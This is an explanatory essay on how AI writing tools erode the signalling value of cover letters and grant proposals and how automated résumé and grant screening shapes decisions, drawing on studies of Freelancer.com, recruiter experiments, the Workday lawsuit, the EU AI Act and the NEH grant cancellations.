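A company that has lost its experienced checkers has to recruit new ones, and it usually sees their written applications first. Suppose the water company advertises for an engineer and can interview only one of two applicants. One has assessed pumping stations for years, and the other has never worked on one. Their degrees look the same, so the manager reads their cover letters.

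An interview is worth $200 to either applicant. The experienced engineer can write a letter about the company's own stations in an hour of her time, worth $50. The other applicant would have to read about pumps for days, at a cost of $300, to write one as good. He would lose $100 even if that letter guaranteed him an interview, so he sends a standard one. The manager can see which letter deals with her stations, so she can pick the right person to interview without understanding any engineering.

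The letter is a signal, just as a polished assessment was before AI. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how such signals work, using education as his example. If an AI tool writes the letters and the applicants only look them over, a letter costs the experienced engineer $2 in effort and the other applicant $3. Both then send a tailored letter, so the manager can do no better than pick at random. The experienced engineer saves $48 in effort but loses $100 because her chance of an interview halves.

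She could try to stand out by writing more. If every page costs her $2 and him $3, he will stop imitating her at about 67 pages, because matching her would then cost him the full $200. But she would have spent $133 and gained only $67 overall, while an ordinary letter and a coin toss bring her $98, so she sends the ordinary letter. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses this choice in a formal model. If the costs are different, strong applicants do pay to stand out, and employers still learn who is able. Even then, AI can leave the market as a whole worse off, because the extra material may cost more than the tool saves.

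### What employers would pay for a tailored letter

Real letters never separated applicants this neatly. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much letters revealed on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short online jobs. Each bid includes a price and a written proposal, which serves as a cover letter. The data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250.

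To measure tailoring, Galdin and Silbert had a language model compare proposals with the job posts they answered and award 0, 1 or 2 points on each of nine criteria. Five were specific to the job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four covered things that could appear in any proposal, such as clear English or relevant experience. Job-specific points counted double, and workers lost them if they had pasted in a near-copy of one of their other proposals. On a small test sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

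Before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, scoring one standard deviation higher for tailoring (a typical gap between proposals) improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. The average bid was about $150. By the spring and summer of 2024, employers still preferred tailored proposals, but the same difference was worth $14.85, or 42 per cent less.

Employers had good reason to favour tailored proposals. In the earlier period, each extra point on the 18-point scale went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the worker, once hired, would finish the job with a five-star rating. In the later period that link was gone. Even before ChatGPT, workers took only about a minute and a half on average to read a post and apply, but those who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and tended to do better work. Among workers who used the website's own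 AI writing tool, those who took longer had lower tailoring scores. The time a worker spent on an application still predicted good work, but employers can't see that time.

These results don't show whether employers ended up with less able workers, because the data don't include ability. Galdin and Silbert therefore modelled the pre-ChatGPT market and inferred each worker's ability from the price she asked and the time she spent applying. They then simulated the same market with proposals that reveal nothing. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 per cent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often.

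Those two percentages come from a simulated market, not from records of whom employers hired after 2022. The simulation treats proposals as worthless, although in 2024 they still had more than half of their value. It also assumes that employers find no new way to judge applicants. And because the model infers ability partly from the effort people put into applying, it may exaggerate the loss if some excellent programmers put little effort into their applications.

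The simulation is still useful for showing who loses. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so when employers had little to go on except price, cheaper and weaker workers got more of the jobs. Visible characteristics such as a worker's reputation on the site were a poor substitute for the proposal, since they explained only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability. Employers gained slightly, because the 5 per cent they saved on wages outweighed the loss from hiring weaker workers. Workers' total gains from the market fell by about 4 per cent.

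### Letters that people still write themselves

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website around April 2023, when it gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui and colleagues measured tailoring more simply, by how much a proposal's distinctive words overlapped with the job post's. According to their November 2026 revision, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52 per cent after the tool arrived, and the link with job offers disappeared.

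Workers used the tool for only about 17 per cent of proposals. The link with callbacks weakened by 70 per cent for those proposals, but it also weakened by 36 per cent for the rest. Some of the rest may have been written with ChatGPT instead. But workers who wrote their own proposals also got less credit for them, because employers couldn't tell who had done so.

Employers who had hired on the site before cut the weight they gave to tailoring by about half, while newcomers cut it by a little over a quarter. The study compared the whole market before and after the tool's release, so other changes in 2023 may have contributed, including the release of the more capable GPT-4 a month before the tool.

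In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, wages fall and hiring drops by about 1.5 per cent, but Cui and colleagues found no change in either. One reason is that real employers could judge workers by their reputation, and they gave it 22 per cent more weight when deciding whom to contact. A drop in hiring as small as the simulated one would also be hard to detect over a few months.

Employers could have made worse choices even though hiring held steady, especially if reputation predicts ability as weakly as Galdin and Silbert estimate. But workers completed about the same share of jobs as before, so a sharp drop in quality seems unlikely.

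The letters may still contain something that a tailoring score misses. More than three-quarters of the proposals written with the tool went out within a minute of the click. A worker who spent about three minutes longer than usual on the AI's draft had a 0.29-percentage-point better chance of winning the job, a large difference when only 0.44 per cent of such proposals won. The editing may have helped, or people may edit more when the job suits them. Galdin and Silbert found that proposals written with the tool became less tailored as workers spent longer on them, so whatever employers liked about the edited ones was probably not a closer match with the job post.

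For *Labor Market Signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues gave 137 students at two Dutch universities an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo in spring 2024. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the four companies, who did not know about the experiment, rated that group's letters more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, and the weaker applicants improved most. But the recruiters were no more inclined to invite that group to an interview than the other students.

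The recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. Students repeatedly asked ChatGPT for help explaining why they wanted the job, but it mainly improved the introductions and conclusions. It removed 39 per cent of the grammatical mistakes but added longer words, so the letters were no clearer overall. The explanation of motives therefore remained informative, at least for now. The students used GPT-3.5, which was behind the best models even then and is far behind those of late 2026. A current model that knows an applicant's history might well write a convincing paragraph about her motives. The sample was also too small to rule out a modest effect of ChatGPT on interviews.

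In a second experiment, 401 recruiters rated some of the same letters. They could not tell better than chance which ones came from students with access to ChatGPT. When the researchers told them which ones did, they became keener on the best of the letters written without it. A good letter can apparently still impress recruiters who know that a person wrote it, but they normally have no way to find out.

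### When AI makes experts easier to recognise

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) tested directly whether readers can tell who knows a subject. According to Columbia Business School, where two of the three researchers work, more than 1,100 job candidates and entrepreneurs each wrote four pitches, two in their own field and two outside it, using ChatGPT for one of each pair. Over 800 evaluators, including hiring managers and investors, then judged how expert the writers were. Unlike employers on Freelancer.com, the researchers knew whether each writer was pitching in their own field, so they could check the evaluators' judgments.

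ChatGPT increased the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 per cent. It also made the evaluators 6 to 9 per cent more likely to want costlier information, such as a background check.

The effect depends on whether AI helps experts or non-experts more. Suppose an expert's pitch deserves 7 out of 10 and a non-expert's deserves 4. If AI raises them to 8 and 7, the gap shrinks from three points to one. An expert writing in a second language might get only 5 without help. If AI raises her to 8 and a non-expert from 4 to 5, the gap grows from one point to three. Cowgill and colleagues found that, among participants from non-English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped experts more and evaluators became better at recognising them. Across all participants, non-experts gained slightly more, but the difference was statistically uncertain. In their model, AI does some harm even when the size of the boost is unrelated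 to expertise, because it adds an element of luck to every pitch.

An increase in errors of 4 to 9 per cent may seem hard to square with the 52 per cent drop on Freelancer.com. But Cui and colleagues measured how much weight employers gave to one feature of a letter, while Cowgill and colleagues measured how wrong evaluators were about the person. In the latter's model, the average squared error is

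(1 − *ρ*²) × the variance of expertise,

where *ρ* is the correlation between the quality of the pitch and the writer's expertise. Suppose AI lowers *ρ* from 0.4 to 0.3. The pitch then accounts for 9 per cent of the differences in expertise instead of 16 per cent, so it has lost 44 per cent of its value. But the squared error rises only from 0.84 to 0.91 of the variance, or by 8 per cent. The evaluators' judgements get only a little worse because they were poor to begin with.

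The evaluators in the experiment also had an advantage over most employers. They knew whether a writer had used AI, as Cui and colleagues pointed out in an earlier draft, so they could allow for it.

### More proposals for the same grants

A grant proposal takes much longer to write than a cover letter, and the effort used to discourage people with little chance of success. If a grant is worth $60,000 to a researcher and the proposal takes $6,000 worth of her time, she will apply only if her chance of winning is better than 10 per cent. If AI cuts the cost to $600, she will apply with any chance above 1 per cent.

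*Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* from the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) reports that applications to 12 of RoRI's partner funders in six countries rose by 17 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and by 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025. Most of the growth came in the last year, when applications increased by about a third. At that 57 per cent growth, a funder that used to make 200 awards from 1,000 applications would now receive 1,570, and its success rate would fall from 20 per cent to under 13. If three experts read each proposal, the funder would need 1,710 more reviews a year to award the same amount of money.

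Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who collected the figures and discussed them in *Nature*, think AI is responsible for much of the increase in applications. Wilsdon points out that the sharp rises began soon after ChatGPT launched. Both accept that some of the changes could have other explanations. Application counts can't show how much of the increase is due to AI, because they don't record who used it. Researchers may also apply more often when university budgets shrink or other funding becomes scarce. Applications rose by 14 per cent for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships and by 142 per cent for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. Applicants to both could use the same AI tools, so something besides AI probably explains much of that difference.

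### Safer proposals

The contents of proposals also seem to be changing. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined applications to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Unsuccessful proposals are normally confidential, but two large universities shared all of theirs from 2021 to 2025, about 1,600 to the NSF and 4,100 to the NIH. The study also used public records of about 131,000 awards.

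The researchers estimated AI use from the words in each project's abstract. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021, before AI writing was common, and noted which words became more or less frequent. They then estimated what share of the sentences in each later abstract resembled the rewritten ones. From 2023 the abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no sign of AI and another in which AI had apparently altered about 10 to 15 per cent of the sentences.

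Qian and colleagues measured how unusual a project was by comparing its abstract with those of all the projects the same agency had funded the year before. They compared each researcher's projects with one another, so differences between bold and cautious researchers could not explain the result. When a researcher's abstract showed more AI use, the project was closer to what the agency had just funded. An increase in AI use from the 25th to the 75th percentile corresponded to a drop of about five places in a 100-place ranking of distinctiveness at the NSF and about four at the NIH.

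This may mean that AI steers researchers towards familiar ideas. But the comparison relies on the text of the abstracts, and AI may describe unusual ideas in more conventional language. Researchers might also use AI for their routine projects and write about the daring ones themselves.

At the NIH, the same increase from low to high AI use was associated with a chance of funding about four percentage points higher, enough to raise a 20% chance to about 24%. There was no clear link at the NSF. Qian and colleagues suggest that the NIH may be more willing to fund incremental projects that are sure to produce papers. The universities also sent far fewer proposals to the NSF, so a real effect there would have been harder to detect.

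NIH awards with more AI use led to about 5 per cent more papers, but not to detectably more papers among the most cited 5 per cent in their field. NSF awards showed no clear difference on either measure. The awards began in 2023 or 2024 and the researchers counted citations up to November 2025, which is very early to judge whether a project produced important work.

NIH reviewers do not seem to have marked down AI-assisted proposals, whereas employers on Freelancer.com did mark down tailored letters. The reviewers may not have noticed the AI, or the proposals may have been clearer and better. If applicants are benefiting because reviewers have not yet adjusted to AI, the advantage should fade as more people use it and reviewers learn to expect polished writing.

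### Choosing whom to test

Banning AI from applications would restore the old signal only if readers could spot its use, and the Dutch recruiters could not. RoRI reports that Rees and Wilsdon also consider a ban practically impossible to enforce. The NIH nevertheless announced in July 2025 that it would not accept applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original work.

A test that AI cannot take for the applicant works better, such as Vaccari's example of a supervised work trial. The water company could ask its two applicants to inspect a small pumping station while one of its engineers watches. If preparing for the trial and getting through it costs the experienced applicant $60 and the other applicant $250, the latter will stay away, just as he once decided against writing a tailored letter.

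But the trial takes half a day of the engineer's time, so the company cannot offer it to everyone. On Freelancer.com, Galdin and Silbert counted an average of 29 applications per job before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. They estimate that employers seriously considered about 12 applications per job before and 17 afterwards, so the share they passed over without serious consideration grew. With 63 applicants, the water company's engineer would need more than six working weeks to watch all the trials.

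If the manager has time for only five trials, someone must first choose five of the 63 applicants, and the letters no longer help much. Software could score all of them in a few minutes. The manager could just as quickly pick applicants whose previous employers she knows of, but that would shut out people who are new to the field. On Freelancer.com, about a fifth of the later applications came from workers who had never won a job there.

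## How automated screening changes hiring decisions

Suppose the water company uses software to choose which five of the 63 applicants get a trial. A human resources officer writes the job description, mostly by updating the one from five years ago. The software compares every résumé with this description and gives each applicant a score out of 100. A recruiter reads the ten highest-scoring résumés, phones those applicants and sends five of them to the head of engineering, who watches the trials and decides whom to hire.

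Of these people, only the head of engineering can tell a good pump engineer from one who only sounds good, and he never hears of the other 58 applicants. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar division of labour as conventional. Generalist recruiters use the applications and a score for how well each résumé matches the job to draw up a shortlist. An expert, often from the team with the vacancy, then interviews the shortlisted applicants.

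| Stage | Who is responsible | What they know about the job | What they are usually measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job description | Human resources officer | What the old description contains and the head of engineering mentions | Getting the advertisement out |
| Scoring | Software supplier | Only what the description contains | Sales and hours saved |
| Shortlist | Recruiter | The description and the scores | Time to fill the post, cost per hire |
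| Trial and decision | Head of engineering | What the work requires | Whether the team gets its work done |

The company can calculate the time to fill the post and the cost per hire on the day the new engineer signs her contract. It learns how well she does the job perhaps a year later, after the recruiter has filled thirty other posts. Reading the 53 résumés that the software ranked lower would take the recruiter an afternoon and raise the cost per hire. Finding a better engineer among them would not improve either of the recruiter's figures. So the recruiter gains by accepting the ranking, much as the staff engineer gained by passing on an assessment he had not read.

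A mistake in the job description can survive every stage of hiring. If the description asks for experience with a program that engineers no longer use, the screening software will favour applicants who mention it, and the recruiter will have no reason to object. The head of engineering may notice that all five finalists have dated skills, but can't see the applicants who were excluded by the mistake.

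### Why the company hears about only half of its mistakes

The water company never sees the rejected applicants at work, so the recruiter gets complaints only about weak finalists, each of whom takes up half a day of the head of engineering's time. Xu, Li and Jiang note in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* that early rejections of qualified people are also irreversible.

These one-sided complaints can make the screening worse, because each weak finalist gives the recruiter a reason to raise the minimum score. A higher minimum should reduce the complaints, but it also turns away more good applicants. The recruiter may therefore believe the process is improving while it gets steadily worse at finding engineers.

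Human recruiters also reject good applicants without learning of the mistake. But if ten companies each have their own recruiter, an applicant whom one underrates still has nine other chances. If all ten use the same software and similar job descriptions, she may get the same low score everywhere.

### Whether a recruiter corrects the software

Most companies have a person who could overrule the screening software. Only 21 per cent reject applicants without human review, according to a 2024 survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). Wilson and colleagues tested how much this review protects applicants when the software prefers one racial group.

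In the experiment, 528 people recruited online screened résumés for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to usher. For each vacancy, they had four minutes to choose three of five male applicants. Four were about equally qualified. Two of the four were White, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, which their names and association memberships indicated. The fifth was unqualified because his experience was for a different job. Participants who rejected him therefore had to choose two applicants from one group and one from the other.

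Without advice, participants favoured the White applicants for well-paid occupations 49 per cent of the time. This rose to 90 per cent when a simulated AI recommended only the two White applicants, and fell to 9 per cent when it recommended only the other two. For badly paid occupations, about 85 per cent of choices followed such one-sided advice. Participants also reproduced milder bias almost exactly. An AI that favoured White applicants in about 74 per cent of its recommendations for well-paid jobs led participants to favour them 75 per cent of the time.

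The AI's advice could still influence participants who thought little of it. Those who rated it as poor were 44.6 per cent less likely to favour White applicants for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-White applicants. Those who called the advice unimportant barely changed their choices when its bias matched the stereotype of White people in well-paid jobs and everyone else in badly paid ones. When the bias went the other way, their choices shifted by 49 per cent. They may have been wary only of the kind of bias they had heard of.

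The four qualified applicants were equally good, so participants did not have to accept a worse one to follow the AI's advice. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a preference in the software can affect who is shortlisted, but weaker evidence that people would choose a clearly worse applicant because an AI recommended them. Wilson and colleagues also simulated the AI's advice, and made the most one-sided versions deliberately extreme. The participants were not necessarily recruiters, although hiring experience made no clear difference to the results. The researchers excluded the 15 per cent of trials in which participants picked the unqualified applicant, whom the AI never recommended. Recruiters might read applications more carefully because their reputations are at stake.

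An earlier experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), did use professionals. In it, 181 recruiters assessed 44 résumés with the help of algorithms of differing quality. Recruiters with the better algorithm spent less time on the résumés and judged them less accurately than those with the worse one. They seem to have responded like the staff engineer in Huang and colleagues' model, who had less reason to check a better AI. Dell'Acqua's algorithms are now old, but the incentive to relax should be stronger with the AI of 2026.

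### Résumés in the software's own style

A language model that scores résumés may also have written some of them. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 résumés that people had written before AI writing became common and had several models produce their own versions. They then asked the models to choose between versions, and accounted for differences in content quality. Most models strongly preferred their own version to the human one, but their preferences between their own version and another model's were less consistent.

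Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model as the employer used were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The bias was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. If the water company's software had this bias, an engineer with a 10 per cent chance of a trial could raise that chance to between 12 and 16 per cent by having the company's model rewrite her résumé.

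Earlier research linked this favouritism to a model's ability to recognise its own writing. Xu and colleagues therefore tried telling the model to ignore where a résumé came from, and combining its vote with those of smaller models that recognise their own writing less well. These measures reduced the bias against human writers by 17 to 63 per cent. The tests used models such as GPT-4o, which are much less capable than those of late 2026, so we don't know how large the bias is today. An employer can measure it by submitting the same career history in several styles and comparing the scores.

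### When the software judges better than people

The best-known argument for following a hiring tool comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), in which Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 companies that recruited for low-skilled service jobs. The companies introduced a computerised test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Its supplier had based the ratings on which answers predicted the performance of earlier workers. Workers hired after the test was introduced stayed about 15 per cent longer than those hired before.

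Managers could overrule the test, and some often hired an applicant rated yellow when one rated green was available. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, the people these managers hired stayed for less time than those the algorithm would have selected. This suggests that the managers had not noticed anything the test missed, and that their intuition was probably worse than a test with a good record. Length of service is only part of what an employer wants, but it matters in jobs with high turnover. The study did not involve generative AI.

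Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, compared an AI tool with professional recruiters. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. Some applicants had a live online interview, while most were invited to record answers to set questions. The AI and four recruiters then scored the same 1,019 interviews on the same criteria. The AI was trained on more than 125,000 expert-rated interviews and used only the transcripts.

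About a year later, the researchers used LinkedIn to check whether each applicant had a new job or role, whether those who had been unemployed had found work, and how senior each applicant's latest position was. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting these outcomes as the recruiters' scores or measures based on the résumés. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day. Recruiters also tended to let an applicant's first answer influence their scores for the rest, and to bunch their ratings together. The share of women would have been over 10 percentage points higher on a shortlist based on the AI's scores than on one based on the recruiters' scores, and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities would have been over 7 points higher.

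Those results are a good reason to doubt that a recruiter's judgement is safer. However, Avery and colleagues measured success in the job market, not how well people performed in the jobs they had applied for. More than 60 per cent of the 100 largest American companies used the same interview platform. If some of the applicants later got jobs through it, the AI's scores may have predicted their success partly by helping to cause it.

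AI can also conduct the interview and leave the judgement to people. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment with a recruitment company that hires entry-level customer service staff in the Philippines. The company received 70,884 applications for 48 job postings. It randomly assigned eligible applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with a voice AI, or a choice between the two. Both kinds of interviewer followed the same guide. Afterwards applicants took a standardised test, and human recruiters made every hiring decision.

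*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, reports that the main comparison covers the 53,660 applications assigned directly to one kind of interviewer. Recruiters made offers to 9.73 per cent of the applicants interviewed by AI and 8.70 per cent of the others, a relative increase of 12 per cent. Applicants in the AI group were also 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to stay for at least a month.

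Much of the increase in people staying reflects the larger number of offers. But recruiters don't seem to have lowered their standards, because among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by an AI were about 6 per cent more likely to start and to stay a month. Jabarian and Henkel report in a 2026 revision that people hired after AI interviews were also no less productive. The recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The transcripts show that AI interviews covered more of the required topics, which gave recruiters more information to base their decisions on.

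A month is a short time to judge a worker, though the recruitment company itself used that period to measure the quality of its hiring. Call-centre work in one country is also very different from pump engineering. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the company after the study ended, as disclosed in the paper.

Aka and colleagues tested a similar tool for junior technical jobs on micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers work. In one experiment, 1,108 applicants completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw only each applicant's résumé and résumé score, while others also saw a report on the interview. An expert manager then interviewed everyone on the two shortlists without knowing which recruiters had chosen them. The manager passed 46 per cent of the people chosen with the report and 29 per cent of those chosen without it. The difference is fairly uncertain, with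 a margin of error of about 17 percentage points either way, and the researchers didn't track applicants after hiring.

### Applicants who leave before anyone scores them

Even an accurate screening tool may leave an employer with a poorer choice of candidates if it causes applicants to drop out. In a second experiment by Aka and colleagues, only about a quarter of the applicants invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview completed it. Avery and colleagues found that 40 per cent of applicants asked to record their answers did so, while 68 per cent of those invited to a live interview attended. In a control group, 85 per cent confirmed their interest by clicking a link. Many well-qualified applicants also dropped out, and women were less likely than men to record an interview.

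The recording seems to have put applicants off more than the AI did. Telling them that an AI, rather than a person, would assess them lowered completion by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Applicants in the Philippines, who could talk with the AI, chose it over a human recruiter 78 per cent of the time.

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports an online experiment in which AI assessment slightly discouraged people from applying. When an AI replaced the human assessor, the share who applied fell by 4.6 percentage points among women and 3.2 among men. Joint assessment by a human and an AI also deterred some people. Women who disliked competition applied least often, yet the AI rated their applications higher than any other group's.

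### A tested tool and an untested score

There is some reason to trust the tools in these studies because researchers compared them with human assessors or later outcomes. Many employers buy a score without any such comparison. The supplier may show that the score matches recruiters' past choices, but this only shows that the software can imitate recruiters. Wilson and colleagues note that independent fairness audits of hiring systems are very rare and that suppliers' own statements are often vague.

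Two scores for the same applicant can differ greatly in how well they predict who will pass an expert's interview, and a recruiter who sees only "84 out of 100" can't tell which kind of score it is. On micro1, recruiters who saw the AI interview reports chose people with lower résumé scores, and more of those people passed the expert's interview. Aka and colleagues also used past records to predict who would pass. When one junior applicant who passed and one who failed were picked at random, a model using the résumé and other conventional information ranked the one who passed higher 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Adding the AI interview raised this to 79 per cent.

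### How to find out whether a screen works

The water company hires too few engineers to learn much from its own records, but it also recruits field technicians. Say 1,000 people apply each year. The software scores them all, the top 200 take a one-hour practical test, and 80 pass. The company can't judge this 40 per cent pass rate without knowing how the other 800 would have done.

To find out, it picks 100 of those 800 at random and gives them the same test. The staff who mark the test must not know the software's scores, or their marks may simply reflect those scores. The table shows three possible results.

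| Passes among 100 random low scorers | Capable people among all 800 low scorers (estimate) | Share of all capable applicants that the software found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 83% |
| 10 | 80 | 50% |
| 40 | 320 | 20% |

In the bottom row, the software did no better than a lottery, sending a fifth of the applicants to the test and finding a fifth of the capable ones. Yet in all three cases the company would have seen the same 80 passes from the people it normally tests. The estimates are rough because the sample has only 100 people. Ten passes would be consistent with about 45 to 140 capable people among the 800, but that is precise enough to tell the middle row from the bottom one.

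The extra tests take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. The company can then rely on the result for later applicants until the supplier changes the software or the job changes.

Recruiters sometimes make exceptions for people with low scores, but the company can't use those people in place of the random sample because they are unlikely to be typical low scorers. A recruiter may have let someone through because a former colleague spoke well of him, for example. Checking whether the hires with the highest scores perform best isn't enough either. Everyone hired through the normal route scored well, and a screen that is good at separating capable people from incapable ones may be of no use in ranking the capable ones.

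Passing the practical test is only a proxy for doing the job well, so the company should hire some of the low scorers who pass and have supervisors who don't know the scores rate all new technicians after a year. For every applicant, it needs to record the score, the software version, the job description and the minimum score that day. It also needs to record whether the applicant got through on score, by random draw or as an exception, how they did in the practical test, whether they accepted an offer, and how they were performing a year later or why they had left. To check for discrimination, it needs to record applicants' age, sex and ethnicity too, and store them where the people making decisions can't see them.

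For the single engineering post, the head of engineering could read all 63 résumés before looking at the scores, which would take about three hours at three minutes each. If his five favourites include none of the software's top-scoring candidates, he can give trials to people from both lists. One comparison proves little, but it would expose a gross error such as the obsolete program in the job description.

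Whether a company will test its software this way depends on how much its mistakes harm it. If the water company needs only 60 technicians, the 80 applicants who pass are enough, and it loses little by overlooking another 80 who are just as good, though those applicants lose a chance of a job. The company has a stronger reason to test its software when good applicants are scarce or when a court might ask how the software works.

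### What the law requires in December 2026

In the United States, an employer can be liable for hiring methods that discriminate unlawfully, even if another company supplied the software. *Mobley v. Workday* may determine when the supplier is liable too. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a human resources software company, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and others. In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally let applicants pursue the age discrimination claim together, and more than 15,000 have joined. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that claims under Californian law also survived in June 2026, because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

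On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group bringing age claims and to refuse nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated.

Workday argues that its customers make the hiring decisions and that there is "no evidence" its AI features scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It also says that applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages.

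If these arguments succeed, suppliers will have a reason to keep a recruiter formally in charge, no matter how closely the recruiter follows the ranking, and little reason to help anyone trace who received a score. If the arguments fail, suppliers will have more reason to test their tools for bias before selling them. Employers can use evidence that a score predicts performance to help defend its use, but a test showing that the software rejects older people more often could help the plaintiffs. An employer worried mainly about lawsuits may therefore prefer not to test, although this won't protect it if applicants obtain the data.

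The European Union's AI Act regulates hiring tools before anyone proves harm. Irlenbusch and colleagues note that it classes AI hiring systems as high-risk and requires human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date for recruitment is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

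From then on, suppliers will have to manage risks, test accuracy and document how their systems work. Employers will have to tell applicants that they are using such a system and assign people with the competence, training and authority to oversee it. The supplier's documentation should make it easier for an employer to find out whether anyone has tested a tool on similar jobs. An employer can more easily appear to comply with the oversight rule without real checking, since a recruiter who approves every ranking looks much like one who examines them. Giving recruiters the authority to overrule the AI may not be enough, since the participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues were also free to ignore it.

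The Act also requires employers to keep the system's logs for at least six months. That helps a rejected applicant who complains promptly, but a company that deletes the logs after six months will no longer have the scores to compare with its new technicians' job performance a year later.

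## How automated screening changes grant decisions

Suppose a university engineer asks for £300,000 to develop a sensor that detects cracks in the floors of old pumping stations before they are visible. The proposal reads well, but the sensor will work only if it can tell a growing crack from the vibration of the pumps. A specialist in structural monitoring would look for that problem at once, but an official at the funding body probably would not.

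Research funders ask specialists to assess proposals. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works at UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder. Once a proposal has passed the eligibility checks, usually two to six academics in the field each score it from 1 to 6. Proposals with low average scores go no further. Panel members read the remaining proposals and their reviews, and give each proposal a provisional score from 0 to 10. The panel then meets and ranks the proposals without knowing how many the budget will cover.

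A funder short of time can use software to check eligibility, reject weak proposals before anyone reads them, stand in for one of the reviewers or summarise the reviews for the panel. No expertise is lost if the software only confirms that an applicant works at an eligible university, but some checks that look administrative need expertise too. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department turned to AI for security vetting after criticism that it had too few staff. Experts warned that AI could misunderstand how research partnerships work, and so miss real espionage, unless people made the final judgement.

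The official who runs a grant competition has to keep to its timetable. UKRI aims to cut its processing times by at least half by 2031. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) reports that UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, told MPs the target made the organisation "gulp". It will be easy to tell whether UKRI has met the target, but a poor choice of projects may take years to show, if it ever does.

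### A question put to ChatGPT 1,162 times

AI can also affect grants that a funder has already awarded. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency, funds work such as archives, exhibitions and scholarly editions. In early 2025 the Trump administration set out to end federal support for DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion), and a cost-cutting team called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) reviewed the NEH's grants. Team members Justin Fox and Nathan Cavanaugh did much of the review. Both held posts at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, and neither had a background in the humanities.

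The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) later sued with two other scholarly associations and published the evidence they obtained. The NEH's own staff had annotated a spreadsheet of grants to flag those at risk of promoting DEI or "gender ideology", and Fox marked every flagged grant as involving DEI. He also made a "Detection List" of keywords, including "gay", "indigenous", "melting pot" and "equality", to find what he called the "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

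Fox gave ChatGPT the NEH database's description of each of 1,162 grants and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters. Its answers went into a spreadsheet. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, and Adam Wolfson, its assistant chair for programmes, listed the grants they recommended keeping.

The terminations went out in early April 2025. Brett Bobley, the NEH's chief information officer, apologised to some grant holders and told them that NEH staff like him "didn't realize it was happening".

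Some accounts of the case count the 1,162 grants that ChatGPT answered questions about, while others count the more than 1,400 that the government cancelled. Neither figure measures how many grants ended because of an AI's answer. ChatGPT could answer no, and a grant could reach the cancellation list without an answer from ChatGPT, for instance because the NEH's staff had flagged it.

Lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh, McDonald and Wolfson under oath in January 2026, and in March the associations asked the federal court in New York to decide the case without a trial. In May Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the terminations were unlawful. She found that the government had discriminated against grant holders because of their viewpoints and violated the guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to end the grants. Her ruling does not forbid agencies from using AI.

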